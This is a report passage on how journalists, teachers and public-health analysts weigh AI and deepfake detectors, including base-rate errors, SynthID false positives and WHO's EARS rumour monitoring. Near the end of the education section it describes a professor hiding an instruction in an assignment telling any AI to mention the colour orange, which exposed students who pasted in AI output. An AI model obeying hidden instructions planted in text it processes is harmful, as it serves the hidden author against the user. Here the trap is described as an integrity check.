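Much of the fact-checkers' caution came from experience. DW had tested audio detectors rigorously and found them too unreliable for fact-checking. Its results on images were often inconclusive, giving probabilities when the fact-checkers needed concrete signs of manipulation. DW had also spent at least three or four years on Digger, a deepfake-detection project with research partners, and still wasn't satisfied enough to adopt the tool fully. VoxUkraine found that image tools did much worse on screenshots than on original files, and that AI tools did worse on video than on images.

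Fact-checkers in both countries told Solopova that human analysts identified deepfakes better and faster than the tools did. That is their own assessment, and people in general are poor judges of AI images. *마두로 생포 사진부터 캄차카 폭설까지 늘어나는 AI 사진…진짜와 가짜를 가릴 수 있을까*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, cites a survey by the research company Conjointly in which people were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, though many had believed they could tell the difference. Professional fact-checkers may do much better because they can also trace a picture's source, but those judging by eye alone have little reason to be confident.

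Journalists' trust in detectors also depends on the professional consequences of a mistake. Solopova's respondents at CORRECTIV said that a fact-checker can easily lose a hard-won reputation through one misleading article among thousands of correct ones. German media also have a duty of diligence, which requires them to trace and justify their conclusions. A detector's score of 92% doesn't adequately explain to a reader why an outlet called a video fake. Fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had similar concerns about verdicts they couldn't explain.

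Solopova asked 13 interviewees how accurate a tool would have to be before they would use it or offer it to a client. The average answer was 70% among Ukrainian fact-checkers and 93% among German ones, and AI developers in each country gave answers similar to the fact-checkers'. These four groups had only 11 people in total (the other two interviewees were government officials), so the gap between the countries may be chance. Solopova considers the sample too small for firm conclusions.

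At either level of accuracy, most "fake" verdicts can still be wrong if few items are fake. In the earlier newsroom example, where 5% of items were fake, 41% of the "fake" verdicts would be right if the tool were 93% accurate on both fakes and genuine items, and 11% if it were 70% accurate. Some respondents accepted an accuracy of around 80% for monitoring disinformation, where finding even part of it helps, but wanted higher accuracy for detecting manipulated audio.

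CORRECTIV also questioned whether a detector would save any work. It traditionally has three people review a finding independently. If the software replaced one of them, the outlet would have to trust it about as much as a colleague. If it were added to the three, the fact-checkers would have another result to consider without having any less work to do.

### Refusing a bad tool, and refusing useful evidence

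Refusing to use a detector is under-reliance only if the detector would have improved the decision, and some detectors would make it worse. Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* reports an AFP investigation of three text detectors that flagged human writing as machine-made and then charged to "humanise" it. One, JustDone AI, rated a human-written report on the US-Iran war as 88% AI content. The tools also flagged nonsense and passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic. Two appeared to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results were scripted.

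Pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated screenshots of a JustDone result to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document. A reporter covering the dispute would have been right to ignore the screenshots.

It is usually hard to tell whether a journalist trusts a detector too much or too little. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* points out that most online detectors disclose too little about how they were developed for users to interpret a result. A journalist who can't test such a tool has good reason to give its results little weight. But the same journalist may be wrong to ignore a watermark check whose maker has explained its limits, and calling both kinds of tool "AI detectors" makes that mistake easier.

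Journalists who reject a tool altogether can also lose useful results if only one of its two verdicts is unreliable. VoxUkraine told Solopova that when AI tools flagged something, they were usually right, but that they often missed fakes a person would easily catch. It makes sense to take such tools' flags seriously and ignore their all-clears. DW, by contrast, looked for tools that performed consistently on both real and fake content, a standard that TrueMedia's service met and Hive did not. This standard is reasonable for a newsroom that wants to use both verdicts, but applying it strictly would exclude any tool with reliable flags and unreliable all-clears.

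How much journalists lose by refusing to use a detector also depends on which fakes it catches. VoxUkraine's fact-checkers complained that AI handled the easy cases, which took them little effort anyway, and failed on the hard ones. If so, they would lose little by doing without it. But tired people can miss even easy fakes, and RBB saw some value in AI as an extra check against mistakes caused by fatigue. A detector could therefore help an expert at the end of a night shift even if it is no use to the same expert when rested and checking a single video.

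Few surveys of journalists ask about detectors, though such surveys are often cited as evidence of scepticism. Peña-Alonso, Peña-Fernández and Meso-Ayerdi (2025), in *Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks*, surveyed 504 journalists in the Basque Country in May and June 2024. Almost 90% thought AI would considerably or significantly increase the risk of disinformation. When asked to choose up to two risks of using AI in their work, 76% chose the difficulty of identifying false content and deepfakes, and 67% chose inaccurate data.

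The survey can't show whether Basque journalists rely on detectors too little, because many respondents evidently worried both about spotting fakes, which might lead them to welcome a detector, and about inaccurate output, which might lead them to avoid one. Journalists who never used AI tended to see a greater risk than those who used it intensively, though the association was weak. Using the tools may have reassured some people, or less worried people may have been more willing to try them.

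Local reporters often don't use detectors because they never get round to it, rather than because they refuse to. Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany, who used AI mainly for help with text. The journalists thought it could also help with fact-checking and verification, but this was mostly a hope for the future. Cifliku and Heuer had shown them videos of two prototype AI tools for processing data, which may have encouraged some of this interest. They also cite research showing that local newsrooms lack the staff and training to adopt new tools.

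In a survey by the trade publication Press Gazette, 64% of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised use of AI. Some may have had no detector, and others one they didn't trust. Press Gazette announced the result while launching its own detection service, so it had a commercial interest in a high figure.

### A fake freelancer, five politicians and a robbed couple

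In May 2025 Wired published a feature by a freelancer who called herself Margaux Blanchard. Nothing in the editing had made the magazine suspicious, according to its own account, which Roush (2025) summarises in *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*. Over the following days the writer failed to supply the details that Wired's payment system required, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two AI detectors, which both rated it as probably human-written.

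According to Press Gazette, Wired looked more closely at the story's details, corresponded further with the writer, and concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. If the editor had relied on the two matching detector results instead, the article could have stayed up longer. The false negatives didn't cause the original mistake, since Wired had published before anyone ran a detector. The detectors also couldn't show whether the people and events in the story were real, because a person could have written every sentence and still invented them. Wired's payment department had found better evidence by trying to establish who the writer was.

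The opposite error appeared in October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. Full Fact had used a version for media professionals for nearly a year, and had been checking politicians' pictures for undisclosed AI. The public version classified five apparently genuine pictures as "made or edited with Google AI". One showed Niamh Salkeld, a Welsh politician, holding posters with supporters, and another came from an account in the name of an MP's guide dog.

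Full Fact didn't accuse any of the politicians. It first assumed someone had lightly edited Salkeld's picture, but her team insisted that nobody had used AI. The people behind the other four pictures also denied using it, at least knowingly, and Full Fact saw no signs of manipulation. The professional version of the detector gave little further help. For a picture of supporters in a car park, it reported "high confidence" of AI use and highlighted the trees in the background. For the guide dog's picture, it located the watermark in a patch of grass.

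Full Fact published an article about the detector. The fact-checkers called the results "likely" false positives, because they couldn't rule out a small edit by software that the politicians didn't know was using AI. After Full Fact contacted Google, the company released an update on 15 October that changed all five results to "Unsure". An outlet that had used the original verdict as its main evidence against a politician would have lost that evidence within days. Even after the update, the detector flagged a picture of a care-home visit by another MP, Órfhlaith Begley, who also denied using AI.

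Google's explanation was that people who check pictures without prior suspicion are more likely to come across an occasional false positive. This is the base-rate problem again, which can matter even with a very accurate tool. Suppose, using invented rates, that a watermark detector catches 90% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags one genuine picture in 1,000. If 1% of the politicians' pictures are AI-made, about 90% of its flags will be right. If only 0.1% are AI-made, more than half of its flags will be wrong. Full Fact didn't try to measure the real rates. Full Fact still considers the detector invaluable, having used it almost daily to identify AI images correctly.

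In the third case, the detectors were right but their results came too late. After protests in France on 17 October 2026, a picture spread that appeared to show an elderly couple in their underwear, surrounded by masked rioters who had supposedly robbed them. Some local French media first reported it as real, and police shared it, according to Jang (2026), in *Elderly Couple in Their Underwear Surrounded by Rioters... “Everyone Was Fooled”*. Google's and OpenAI's detectors then found signs of AI. The picture also had visible flaws, such as missing fingers and background faces that ran together. The same media corrected their reports. Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, also relied on detection tools to identify the picture as synthetic.

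Google's public detector was already available when the picture appeared. Jang doesn't report whether the French newsrooms tried it before publishing, but if they didn't, they missed a quick check. In January, foreign media had similarly used a fake picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, under arrest. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that its maker later admitted using AI, and a SynthID check also identified the picture as AI-generated. By then the White House's X account had reposted a congressman's post containing the picture, which must have made it look more credible.

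Journalists could still have read too much into the results on the French picture. The first version seems to have come from Google's Gemini, while a later, sharper version carried signs of OpenAI's technology. A journalist who checked only the sharper version would have known that OpenAI's software had processed it, but that could also be true of a genuine photograph someone had tried to sharpen. And a fake picture doesn't prove that no robbery took place. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing During Oct. 17 Riots* (2026) avoided this mistake by describing the incident as unconfirmed.

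### Deadlines, sources and the size of the newsroom

A deadline makes every other check more burdensome, so it can push journalists towards either error. In the earlier example, an item was worth checking if it had a 10% to 90% chance of being fake. If the deadline makes the check four times as burdensome, that range shrinks to between 40% and 60%. A journalist whose detector has just raised the chance from 5% to 32% should now publish without checking, if her only choices are to publish, check or drop the item. For a journalist who began with a stronger suspicion, the same verdict may raise the chance past 60% and lead her to drop the item without ringing anyone.

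Journalists under time pressure rely too much on detectors partly because they don't consider other options. They can usually hold the item for an hour or publish the rest of the story without it. Waiting may do much less harm than they expect, particularly if being first matters more to the newsroom than to its readers.

A journalist can reasonably weigh her prior suspicion alongside a detector's flag, as Google's reply to Full Fact implies. But she counts the flag twice if it makes her doubts feel stronger and she then treats those stronger doubts as separate evidence. Writing down her reasons before she opens the detector would help her notice this. For similar reasons, DW wants its journalists to be able to verify an item independently before they consult AI.

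Journalists find it harder to avoid over-relying on detectors when they have few other sources. Sohrawardi told the University of Mississippi that journalists should be able to verify anything from its context without a detector, though it would take longer. This seems too optimistic for private recordings. In January 2024, a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified. But as CJR recounts, many reporters went to the suburb to interview parents, which spread the allegation further, and the principal received death threats.

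A disgruntled employee had cloned the principal's voice. Local police needed two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish where the clip came from, and officials didn't announce the result until April. No local reporter could have matched that investigation on deadline. Reporters had little else to go on, so a detector would have been tempting, though probably unreliable. The outlets' best option was probably to wait for other evidence before reporting the remarks, since the word "unverified" did little to protect the principal.

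Concern for their reputation seems to make journalists reluctant to publish a detector's verdict as proof, which is sensible, but it may have less effect on decisions that readers never see. An outlet that calls a genuine photograph fake will probably hear from the photographer, but probably not if it quietly drops the photograph because of a false positive. Journalists could therefore rely too much on "fake" verdicts fairly often without leaving any record, so published incidents are a poor guide to how often this happens. Journalists in the role-playing study were also more thorough with high-impact videos, which suggests that a wrong verdict on a minor story is more likely to go unchallenged.

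Large newsrooms can work out which detector results to trust. DW had the staff to compare several detectors and reject some of them, and Full Fact had used Google's tool for long enough to find a cluster of odd results and question the company about them. A local paper with a handful of reporters can seldom do either. It may go without a detector, as most of the reporters Cifliku and Heuer interviewed seem to have done, or it may use whatever tool is free and have no way of knowing when to doubt it. *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice* (Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 journalists and experts, emphasises the importance of data literacy in dealing with deepfakes, but small newsrooms have the least time to acquire it.

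## How do educators use and judge detectors?

Some educators use verification software to teach pupils how to judge what they see online. Many more run AI-text detectors on pupils' homework. These detectors check whether a chatbot wrote an essay, not whether the essay is accurate, so this isn't disinformation detection. But it is a useful comparison because it is the best-documented case of educators acting on a detector's result.

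### Verification tools in lessons

Teaching materials already recommend detectors. PBS's *AI Unlocked* (2025), a 50-minute lesson plan for American pupils in grades 6 to 12, has them examine content with reverse image search and "AI detection apps". A handout from Seguin ISD, a Texas school district, suggests specialised deepfake detectors when a video's authenticity is critical. No published study seems to have measured whether teachers or pupils follow a disinformation detector's correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones.

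The closest evidence is about InVID-WeVerify, a browser extension that many fact-checkers use. It searches for earlier copies of an image, splits videos into still frames and applies forensic filters that highlight possible alterations, but users draw their own conclusions. *Teachers' views on disinformation and media literacy supported by a tool* (Nygren, Frau-Meigs and colleagues, 2022) reports on 34 teachers, school librarians and teacher trainers in France, Romania, Spain and Sweden who tried it in February 2020. Few had used any fact-checking tool before. The participants thought it suited professionals better than pupils, and the Swedish teachers expected pupils to find it "super hard to use". One suggested giving pupils carefully selected images, because those who picked their own from the day's news might end up with nothing. All 34 had volunteered, so they were probably more interested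 in the subject than most of their colleagues.

Pupils did better than these teachers had feared. Nygren, Guath and colleagues (2021), in *Combatting Visual Fake News with a Professional Fact-Checking Tool in Education*, tested 238 pupils aged 16 to 18 in the same four countries, before and after two hours of lessons. In each test, they rated the credibility of a misleading image, a misleading video and a genuine news item. The average score rose from 12.2 to 13.2 out of 21. Pupils became better at doubting the misleading items but not at recognising the genuine one.

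The share of pupils who said they had used digital tools in the test rose from 14% to 44%, and those who used them scored higher. This doesn't show that InVID-WeVerify helped, because the trial had no control group and the lessons also taught other ways of checking. An ordinary Google search also counted as a digital tool, and the more capable pupils may have been more willing to use one.

Teachers in all four countries singled out the forensic filters as useful. This is a little worrying because Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) found in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* that free forensic tools caught most fakes but also flagged many genuine images. A pupil who takes a highlighted patch as proof of tampering may learn to distrust real photographs.

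### Lateral reading and source ratings

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its claims. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (Goodsett, 2026), an article for academic librarians, cites several studies in which lateral reading made students' evaluations of sources more accurate. It can also answer questions that a deepfake detector can't. For example, a pupil who searched for other coverage of the Glasgow fire video could have found out where the fire was, and would have had evidence to discuss in class.

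But lateral reading takes effort and some knowledge. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 Swedish students, some of whom had a fact-checking workshop during part of one lesson. Three months later, the workshop had not significantly improved how well they judged news, and they didn't report using digital tools more often. Nygren and Efimova also cite research showing that people who read laterally without knowing much about current events can be misled by the poor sources they find.

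Goodsett objects that such methods depend on willpower while someone is scrolling. Detectors take less work, but the objection still applies to them because a pupil has to suspect a post before she checks it.

Source ratings avoid the problem by appearing automatically. According to a NewsGuard (2023) handout, journalists rather than software rate the sites, and the company's browser extension is free for users in schools and libraries. In the best test of the extension, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics encouraged a random sample of more than 3,000 adults to install it in 2020. Nieman Lab reports that this did not significantly change belief in misinformation or trust in institutions. The ratings might still work in a lesson where a teacher asks why a site scored badly, but the experiment didn't test that.

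### Text detectors and teachers' own judgement

In a 2025 survey of American public-school teachers of grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used text detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them, according to Fortune (2026). The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* (2026) attributes the 43% figure to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. These figures measure how many teachers use detectors, not how much weight they give the results.

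Trust in detectors doesn't always come from experience with them. *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools* (Vital, Balahadia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 213 Filipino teachers, and 59% reported no previous use of detectors or training in them. Teachers who trusted detectors more also tended to consider them fairer and more effective (a correlation of 0.70). Since most of the teachers had never used a detector, many of these opinions can't have been based on what Lee and See call performance.

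Teachers aren't good at recognising machine-written work unaided. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports an experiment in which high-school teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. They identified the student's essay about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for students and 50% for guessing. Marking is harder, because a teacher reads one essay at a time and doesn't know whether a machine wrote any of them. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) summarises two studies in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably tell the difference, and both groups were overconfident. It also cites a test at UK universities in which 94% of AI-written submissions went undetected.

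That confidence may be fading. *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* (Nelson, 2026) cites a Coursera survey in which 26% of teachers felt able to spot AI-written work, down from 42% in 2023. Less confidence is probably appropriate, but it could also make teachers rely more on detectors.

University lecturers with access to a detector did not always act on its results in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* (Perkins, Roe and colleagues, 2023). The researchers slipped 22 AI-written assignments into the marking of 15 lecturers. Turnitin, a commercial detector, found some AI content in 20 of them, although the researchers had written their prompts to evade it. The lecturers reported only 12 for possible misconduct, so they did not report at least eight that Turnitin had flagged. They may have relied on the detector too little, or they may have wanted more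 than a score before reporting anyone. The figures cover only AI-written work, so they don't show how often staff would have reported honest students.

An experiment on grading gives more reason to worry about over-reliance. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with every answer already marked right or wrong, plus a provisional grade of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 chose grades that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. The gap was about 0.3 points wider among teachers who thought an AI had given it. When the work deserved a 2, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought the 5 came from a colleague or an AI.

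Teachers corrected an unfairly harsh grade less fully when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, even though they rated the AI less favourably. A detector's "machine-written" verdict is also harsh on the pupil, and teachers may defer to it in the same way. A detector's mistake should be harder to correct in one respect, because teachers have no right answer to check it against.

### Accusing a pupil

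An NPR report (2025), excerpted on the blog AI in Higher Ed (2025), describes a false accusation in Prince George's County, Maryland. A teacher ran work by a student named Ostovitz through a detector and concluded that she had used AI. According to the student's side, the teacher no longer believed this after a meeting about it. The district did not make the teacher available for an interview. It said that it doesn't pay for detectors and advises staff not to rely on them, and that the teacher had used one independently.

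A teacher knows who submitted an essay, while a journalist often can't reach whoever first posted a video. The teacher can ask the student to explain an argument, or can compare the essay with the student's earlier work. Oklahoma State University advises instructors to begin with a conversation and, if they remain suspicious, to have the student redo the assignment under supervision, for example as an oral exam. An oral exam shows whether the student understands the material, which may be all the teacher needs for a grade. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the essay, because a student can study a chatbot's text beforehand and an honest student can freeze.

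Conversations with students about suspected AI misuse can also go wrong. In an earlier survey reported by Education Week (2024), 40% of teachers said a student had got into trouble for how they reacted when a teacher or principal raised the issue. Anger is poor evidence of guilt, since a falsely accused student has good reason to be angry.

A newsroom that wrongly calls a photograph fake damages its own reputation, whereas a teacher's mistake mainly harms the pupil. The teacher may also never discover the mistake, because a newly generated essay has no original, unlike a doctored picture, which a journalist may be able to trace to its original. Education Week's *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (2026) reports that teachers often can't prove that a pupil used AI, and that pupils struggle to prove they didn't. It also describes a Harvard research centre's interviews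 with 31 teenagers. Some said they deliberately wrote worse to avoid suspicion, so a detector can harm even pupils it never flags.

### Should a score count as evidence?

Many institutions now agree that they should not find a student guilty of misconduct on a detector score alone, as Turnitin's own guidance also advises. They disagree about whether to consider the score at all. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education*, a Boise State University committee concluded that universities have too little to gain from adopting detectors or using their output as evidence of misconduct. It cited unreliable results, more errors on multilingual students' writing, and the difficulty of giving students a fair process. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* reports that a growing number of universities, including Yale and Cornell, have adopted a weaker rule,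 banning or discouraging the use of detectors as primary evidence.

The standard of proof makes a large difference to whether a flag seems sufficient to penalise a student. The University of Minnesota's *Hard Conversations* tells instructors to talk to the student, and to consider a penalty if misconduct is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates put AI text straight into their work, though the share of essays that are machine-written could be lower. If it were also 12%, the example detector used earlier, which catches 90% of fakes and flags 10% of genuine items, would flag 108 machine-written essays and 88 honest ones out of 1,000. A flag would be right 55% of the time, so an instructor who skipped the conversation could consider the standard met, although 45% of the flagged students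 were innocent.

If the detector flagged only 0.5% of honest essays, as the best one did in Jabarian and Imas's tests, a flag would be right 96% of the time. That is a serious reason not to treat all detectors alike. But even a correct flag may not establish misconduct. As the University of Kentucky points out, a score can't show whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph or tidied up a student's draft, and a course may allow only one of these.

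Supporters of a ban can also object that investigating flags is a burden even if nobody is punished. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* points to the time staff spend on meetings, reviews and appeals.

The best argument for keeping detectors is that teachers will go on suspecting pupils without them. In a 2024 Common Sense Media poll, about 10% of American teenagers said a teacher had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. The figure was 20% among Black teenagers and 7% among white ones. NewsOne's *Black Students Are Disproportionately Falsely Accused Of Using AI To Cheat* reports that 27% of those wrongly flagged said their work had not gone through a detector. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and the poll can't show whether software or teachers caused the racial gap. If teachers did, banning detectors would not remove it.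 An accurate detector could also protect a pupil. If a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that an essay is machine-written, a "human" verdict from the better detector above should reduce that to about 9%.

Nelson, a product director at Turnitin, argues that detectors give teachers the confidence to start a conversation. She has a commercial interest, and a false positive would give teachers confidence they shouldn't have. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* allows a score only as a supplement to more reliable evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also recommends combining scores with other information, and recommends that institutions agree on rules instead of leaving each instructor to decide. Teachers may not follow those rules, as in the Ostovitz case.

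Other signs of AI use, like a second detector's score, add much only if they are independent of the first score. A teacher's feeling that the prose is too smooth may not be independent. Saved drafts are better evidence, as was a trap set by Timothy Paustian, a biology professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He hid an instruction in an assignment telling any AI to mention the colour orange in the third paragraph. The trap caught 60 of 350 students, and few honest students would have mentioned orange by chance. According to the Straits Times, current models ignore such instructions. If a teacher can't get any independent evidence, the cautious policy of using scores only to supplement other evidence has the same result as banning detectors.

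## How do public-health workers use and judge automated monitoring?

Public-health workers want to know which rumours are growing, which questions nobody has answered, and whether to respond. They seldom need to know whether one post is false. WHO's *What is the pilot and why is it important?* gives the example of a health-ministry official who notices some posts about unproven COVID-19 cures. The official can open a dashboard to see whether the subject is coming up more often or those posts were a one-off.

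Health workers therefore usually have to judge a count or a trend. It may come from AI software, but according to *Four Key Questions to Guide Human Rights–based Social Listening during Infodemics*, social listening also draws on telephone hotlines, radio talk shows and records of community meetings.

### From posts to a response

The dashboard in WHO's example belongs to EARS (Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening), which WHO launched in December 2020. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that covered 30 countries and nine languages.

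EARS starts by collecting public posts that match a list of COVID-19 search terms for each country and language. The posts come from Twitter, Facebook pages, forums, blogs and news comments. EARS keeps only those with location data, and it leaves out retweets so that a few viral accounts don't dominate the counts.

EARS then sorts the posts into 41 categories, such as "Modes of Transmission", "Faith" and "Myths". Experts write a list of keywords for each category, and the algorithm links posts that use similar words. It labels the posts that best match the keywords, spreads those labels to closely linked posts, and repeats this until the labels stop changing. EARS drops posts that fit no category. It had collected 215 million posts by February 2022 and categorised about 34% of them.

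Further classifiers estimate whether a post asks a question, and whether its author is a man, a woman or an organisation. EARS then calculates how fast each category is growing, which White and colleagues call its velocity:

velocity = (posts this week − weekly average over four weeks) / weekly average over four weeks

A velocity of 15% or more triggers an alert. White and colleagues chose that threshold from analysts' experience.

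An analyst still has to judge whether the posts are true and whether they matter. This involves reading some of them, comparing them with other evidence and writing up the result, usually as an "insight report" with recommendations. UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) tells analysts to choose their question before they select any data.

WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024) covers doubts about a new malaria vaccine in South Sudan. Its analysts took hesitant comments by some online users as a sign that people didn't trust the vaccine enough, and recommended working with community leaders and addressing fears through direct contact. A few comments are weak evidence about a whole country, but they may be enough to justify this advice, which would do little harm if the doubts turned out to be rare.

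### How well EARS sorted posts

White and colleagues tested how well EARS sorted English and Spanish posts from January and February 2022, which reviewers had labelled by hand. In English, 68% of the posts that EARS put in a category belonged there (its precision), and it found 82% of the posts that belonged (its recall). In Spanish, precision was 45% and recall was 65%, so more than half the posts in a typical Spanish category did not belong there.

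EARS still did better than a search for the same keywords, which had a precision of 51% in English and 36% in Spanish. For example, the keyword search filed a religious post under "The Cause of the Virus", while EARS correctly filed it under "Faith". White and colleagues give no test results for the other seven languages. EARS assigns each post to only one category, so a post about both side effects and vaccine policy counts towards at most one of them.

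It is unclear whether EARS is still running. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* (2026) lists it among the tools WHO has developed, but the listing doesn't confirm that anyone still updates it. WHO has continued to invest in a broader system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans public information for signs of health threats. More than 110 member states use EIOS, and WHO launched a new version with AI features in October 2025, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025).

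### A rumour that only seems to grow

A count can be far too high and still show the right trend, as long as the errors stay the same from week to week. When a rumour is rare, even a small change in the errors can outweigh any change in how often it appears.

Suppose that in a normal week a health agency monitors 100,000 posts about a vaccine, and 100 of them repeat a rumour that the vaccine causes infertility. Its classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 80 posts correctly and 999 wrongly. The table compares that week with three others, and all the figures are invented.

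| Week | All posts | Posts with the rumour | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Change from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 999 | 1,079 | |
| Vaccine in the news | 200,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,999 | 2,079 | +93% |
| People joke about the rumour | 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,299 | 1,379 | +28% |
| Rumour doubles | 100,000 | 200 | 160 | 998 | 1,158 | +7% |

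Under a 15% rule like the one in EARS, the agency would get an alert in both weeks when the rumour hadn't grown, and none in the week when it had doubled.

The agency can correct for the busy news week by dividing the flagged posts by all posts, which gives about 1% in both weeks. That doesn't help in the third week, when jokes that use the rumour's vocabulary have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.3%. If the analyst knows the classifier's current error rates, a formula can estimate how common the rumour really is:

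true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the normal week, the formula gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct share. But if the analyst thinks the false-positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the result is 0.23%, more than twice the true share. For rare rumours, the formula requires more precise error rates than anyone is likely to have.

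Reading a sample of the flagged posts works better. If the analyst reads 200 chosen at random from each week, about 15 will contain the rumour in the normal week, about 28 in the week when it doubles, and about eight in the busy news week. Multiplying the share of the sample that contains the rumour by the total number of flagged posts shows roughly how many of them contain it. Samples vary by chance, so a doubling would usually be visible but a rise of 20% would not.

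Small categories can also trigger alerts by chance, even with a perfect classifier. If a category receives about 100 unrelated posts a week, random variation alone will push the count at least 15% above its recent average in roughly one week in ten. With 10,000 posts a week, that would almost never happen.

### What the counts leave out

Post counts are a poor measure of how many people believe something. In Mexico, organisations wrote almost half the posts that EARS analysed for 2021, so a rise could reflect a publicity campaign. Counts that leave out retweets can also understate how far a claim has spread, because a single false post that thousands of people share may barely change the total. The share of users' posts that contain health misinformation also depends on the platform, and ranged from less than 1% to almost 30% in reviews cited in *Proposing a Conceptual Framework*.

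Online attention is also a poor guide to disease burden. *Noise and neglect* (2026) compared the two for several insect-borne diseases in India. Lymphatic filariasis got more attention than its burden warranted, while chikungunya and kala-azar got too little. An agency that set its priorities by the number of posts would neglect those two diseases even if its software classified every post correctly.

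Many people never appear in the data. Twitter supplied 93% of the posts that EARS collected. The United States accounted for 38% of posts, and the Democratic Republic of Congo for less than 0.1%. Health workers can filter by country, but for the Democratic Republic of Congo that shows only what a small and probably unusual group of people are saying.

More than half of households in Uganda rely on radio for news, according to WHO's *Immunizing the public against misinformation*. The UN's Global Pulse initiative has used speech recognition there to turn call-in programmes into English text that software can search. This allows monitoring to include people who aren't online, though mistakes in transcription or translation can cause mistakes in classification.

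*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that models which classify attitudes to vaccines can also become less accurate when the conversation changes, and need regular, costly retraining. WHO's team reviewed the EARS categories and keywords regularly, but the published accuracy figures come from two months in early 2022. They are weak evidence of how well EARS sorted posts a year earlier, when vaccines were new, or how well it would sort posts about another disease.

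Health workers may also miss real warnings because they get too many alerts. Between December 2020 and February 2022, EARS produced an average of 29 alerts per category for Mexico, counting men's and women's posts separately. With 41 categories, that is nearly 20 a week for one country. Users of the first version of EIOS complained of information overload, according to a presentation by Morgan (2025). An analyst who gets this many alerts may reasonably skip most of them, but in its first week a new rumour may look no different from a random fluctuation.

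### The Robert Koch Institute's plan

Germany's national public-health institute, the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), has designed a procedure in which no automated count leads directly to action. Boender, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany*, considered 42 data sources and kept 16. Some are online sources, such as Twitter and Google searches. Others are the institute's own, including calls and emails from the public, questions at press conferences, and its scientists' views on what most needs explaining. The rest are surveys and reports by other organisations.

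Each week, members of a small team would go through their assigned sources and sort what they found by subject, adding new subjects as needed. They would then meet to compare results, and the team leader would draft a report. The team would rate each theme by how much it could discourage people from protecting their health and by how often it appeared compared with earlier weeks. A theme that could put many people off vaccination and was spreading widely would rank as high risk, while one that worried only a few people would rank as low. The team would also record whether each theme was increasing, stable or decreasing. The institute's president would have to approve the report before partners received it.

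This would guard against several of the mistakes above. Surveys include people who never post, and calls from the public show what worries people enough to ask about. A false rise caused by a Twitter classifier probably wouldn't appear in either.

Boender and colleagues suggest that a theme found in many sources may be more important than one found in few. This is reasonable only if the sources are fairly independent. They also point out that journalists carry topics from Twitter into other media. A rumour could appear on Twitter, then in press questions and then in calls from worried readers, without three groups having raised it independently.

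The plan has other weaknesses, most of which Boender and colleagues acknowledge. It would largely miss people in Germany who don't speak German. Even weekly reports may be too slow for a rumour that spreads in days, and the president's approval would add to the delay. Many of the team's ratings would be subjective. The institute had intended to use free Twitter tools, but Twitter changed its charges for data access, and this change would also be a problem for EARS. Boender and colleagues had not yet piloted the plan when they published it in June 2023, so it shows how one institute meant to use automated signals rather than how well its staff used them.

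### What analysts say about their tools

*Informing social media analysis for public health* (White, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024), a survey by WHO and UNICEF staff, is the best evidence on the people who do this work. Between December 2022 and February 2023, the survey drew 417 responses, 162 of them complete, from people who had analysed social media for public health since 2020. About 30% of those who named a region worked on Africa. Respondents averaged 4.4 years' experience, but 61% spent a quarter of their working time or less on this analysis.

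Only 39% of survey respondents agreed that their monitoring platform fully met their needs. Many of these tools come from marketing, where companies use them to track how often people mention their brands. When choosing a tool, respondents cared most that it was cheap or free. Together they worked in 56 languages, far more than most platforms cover.

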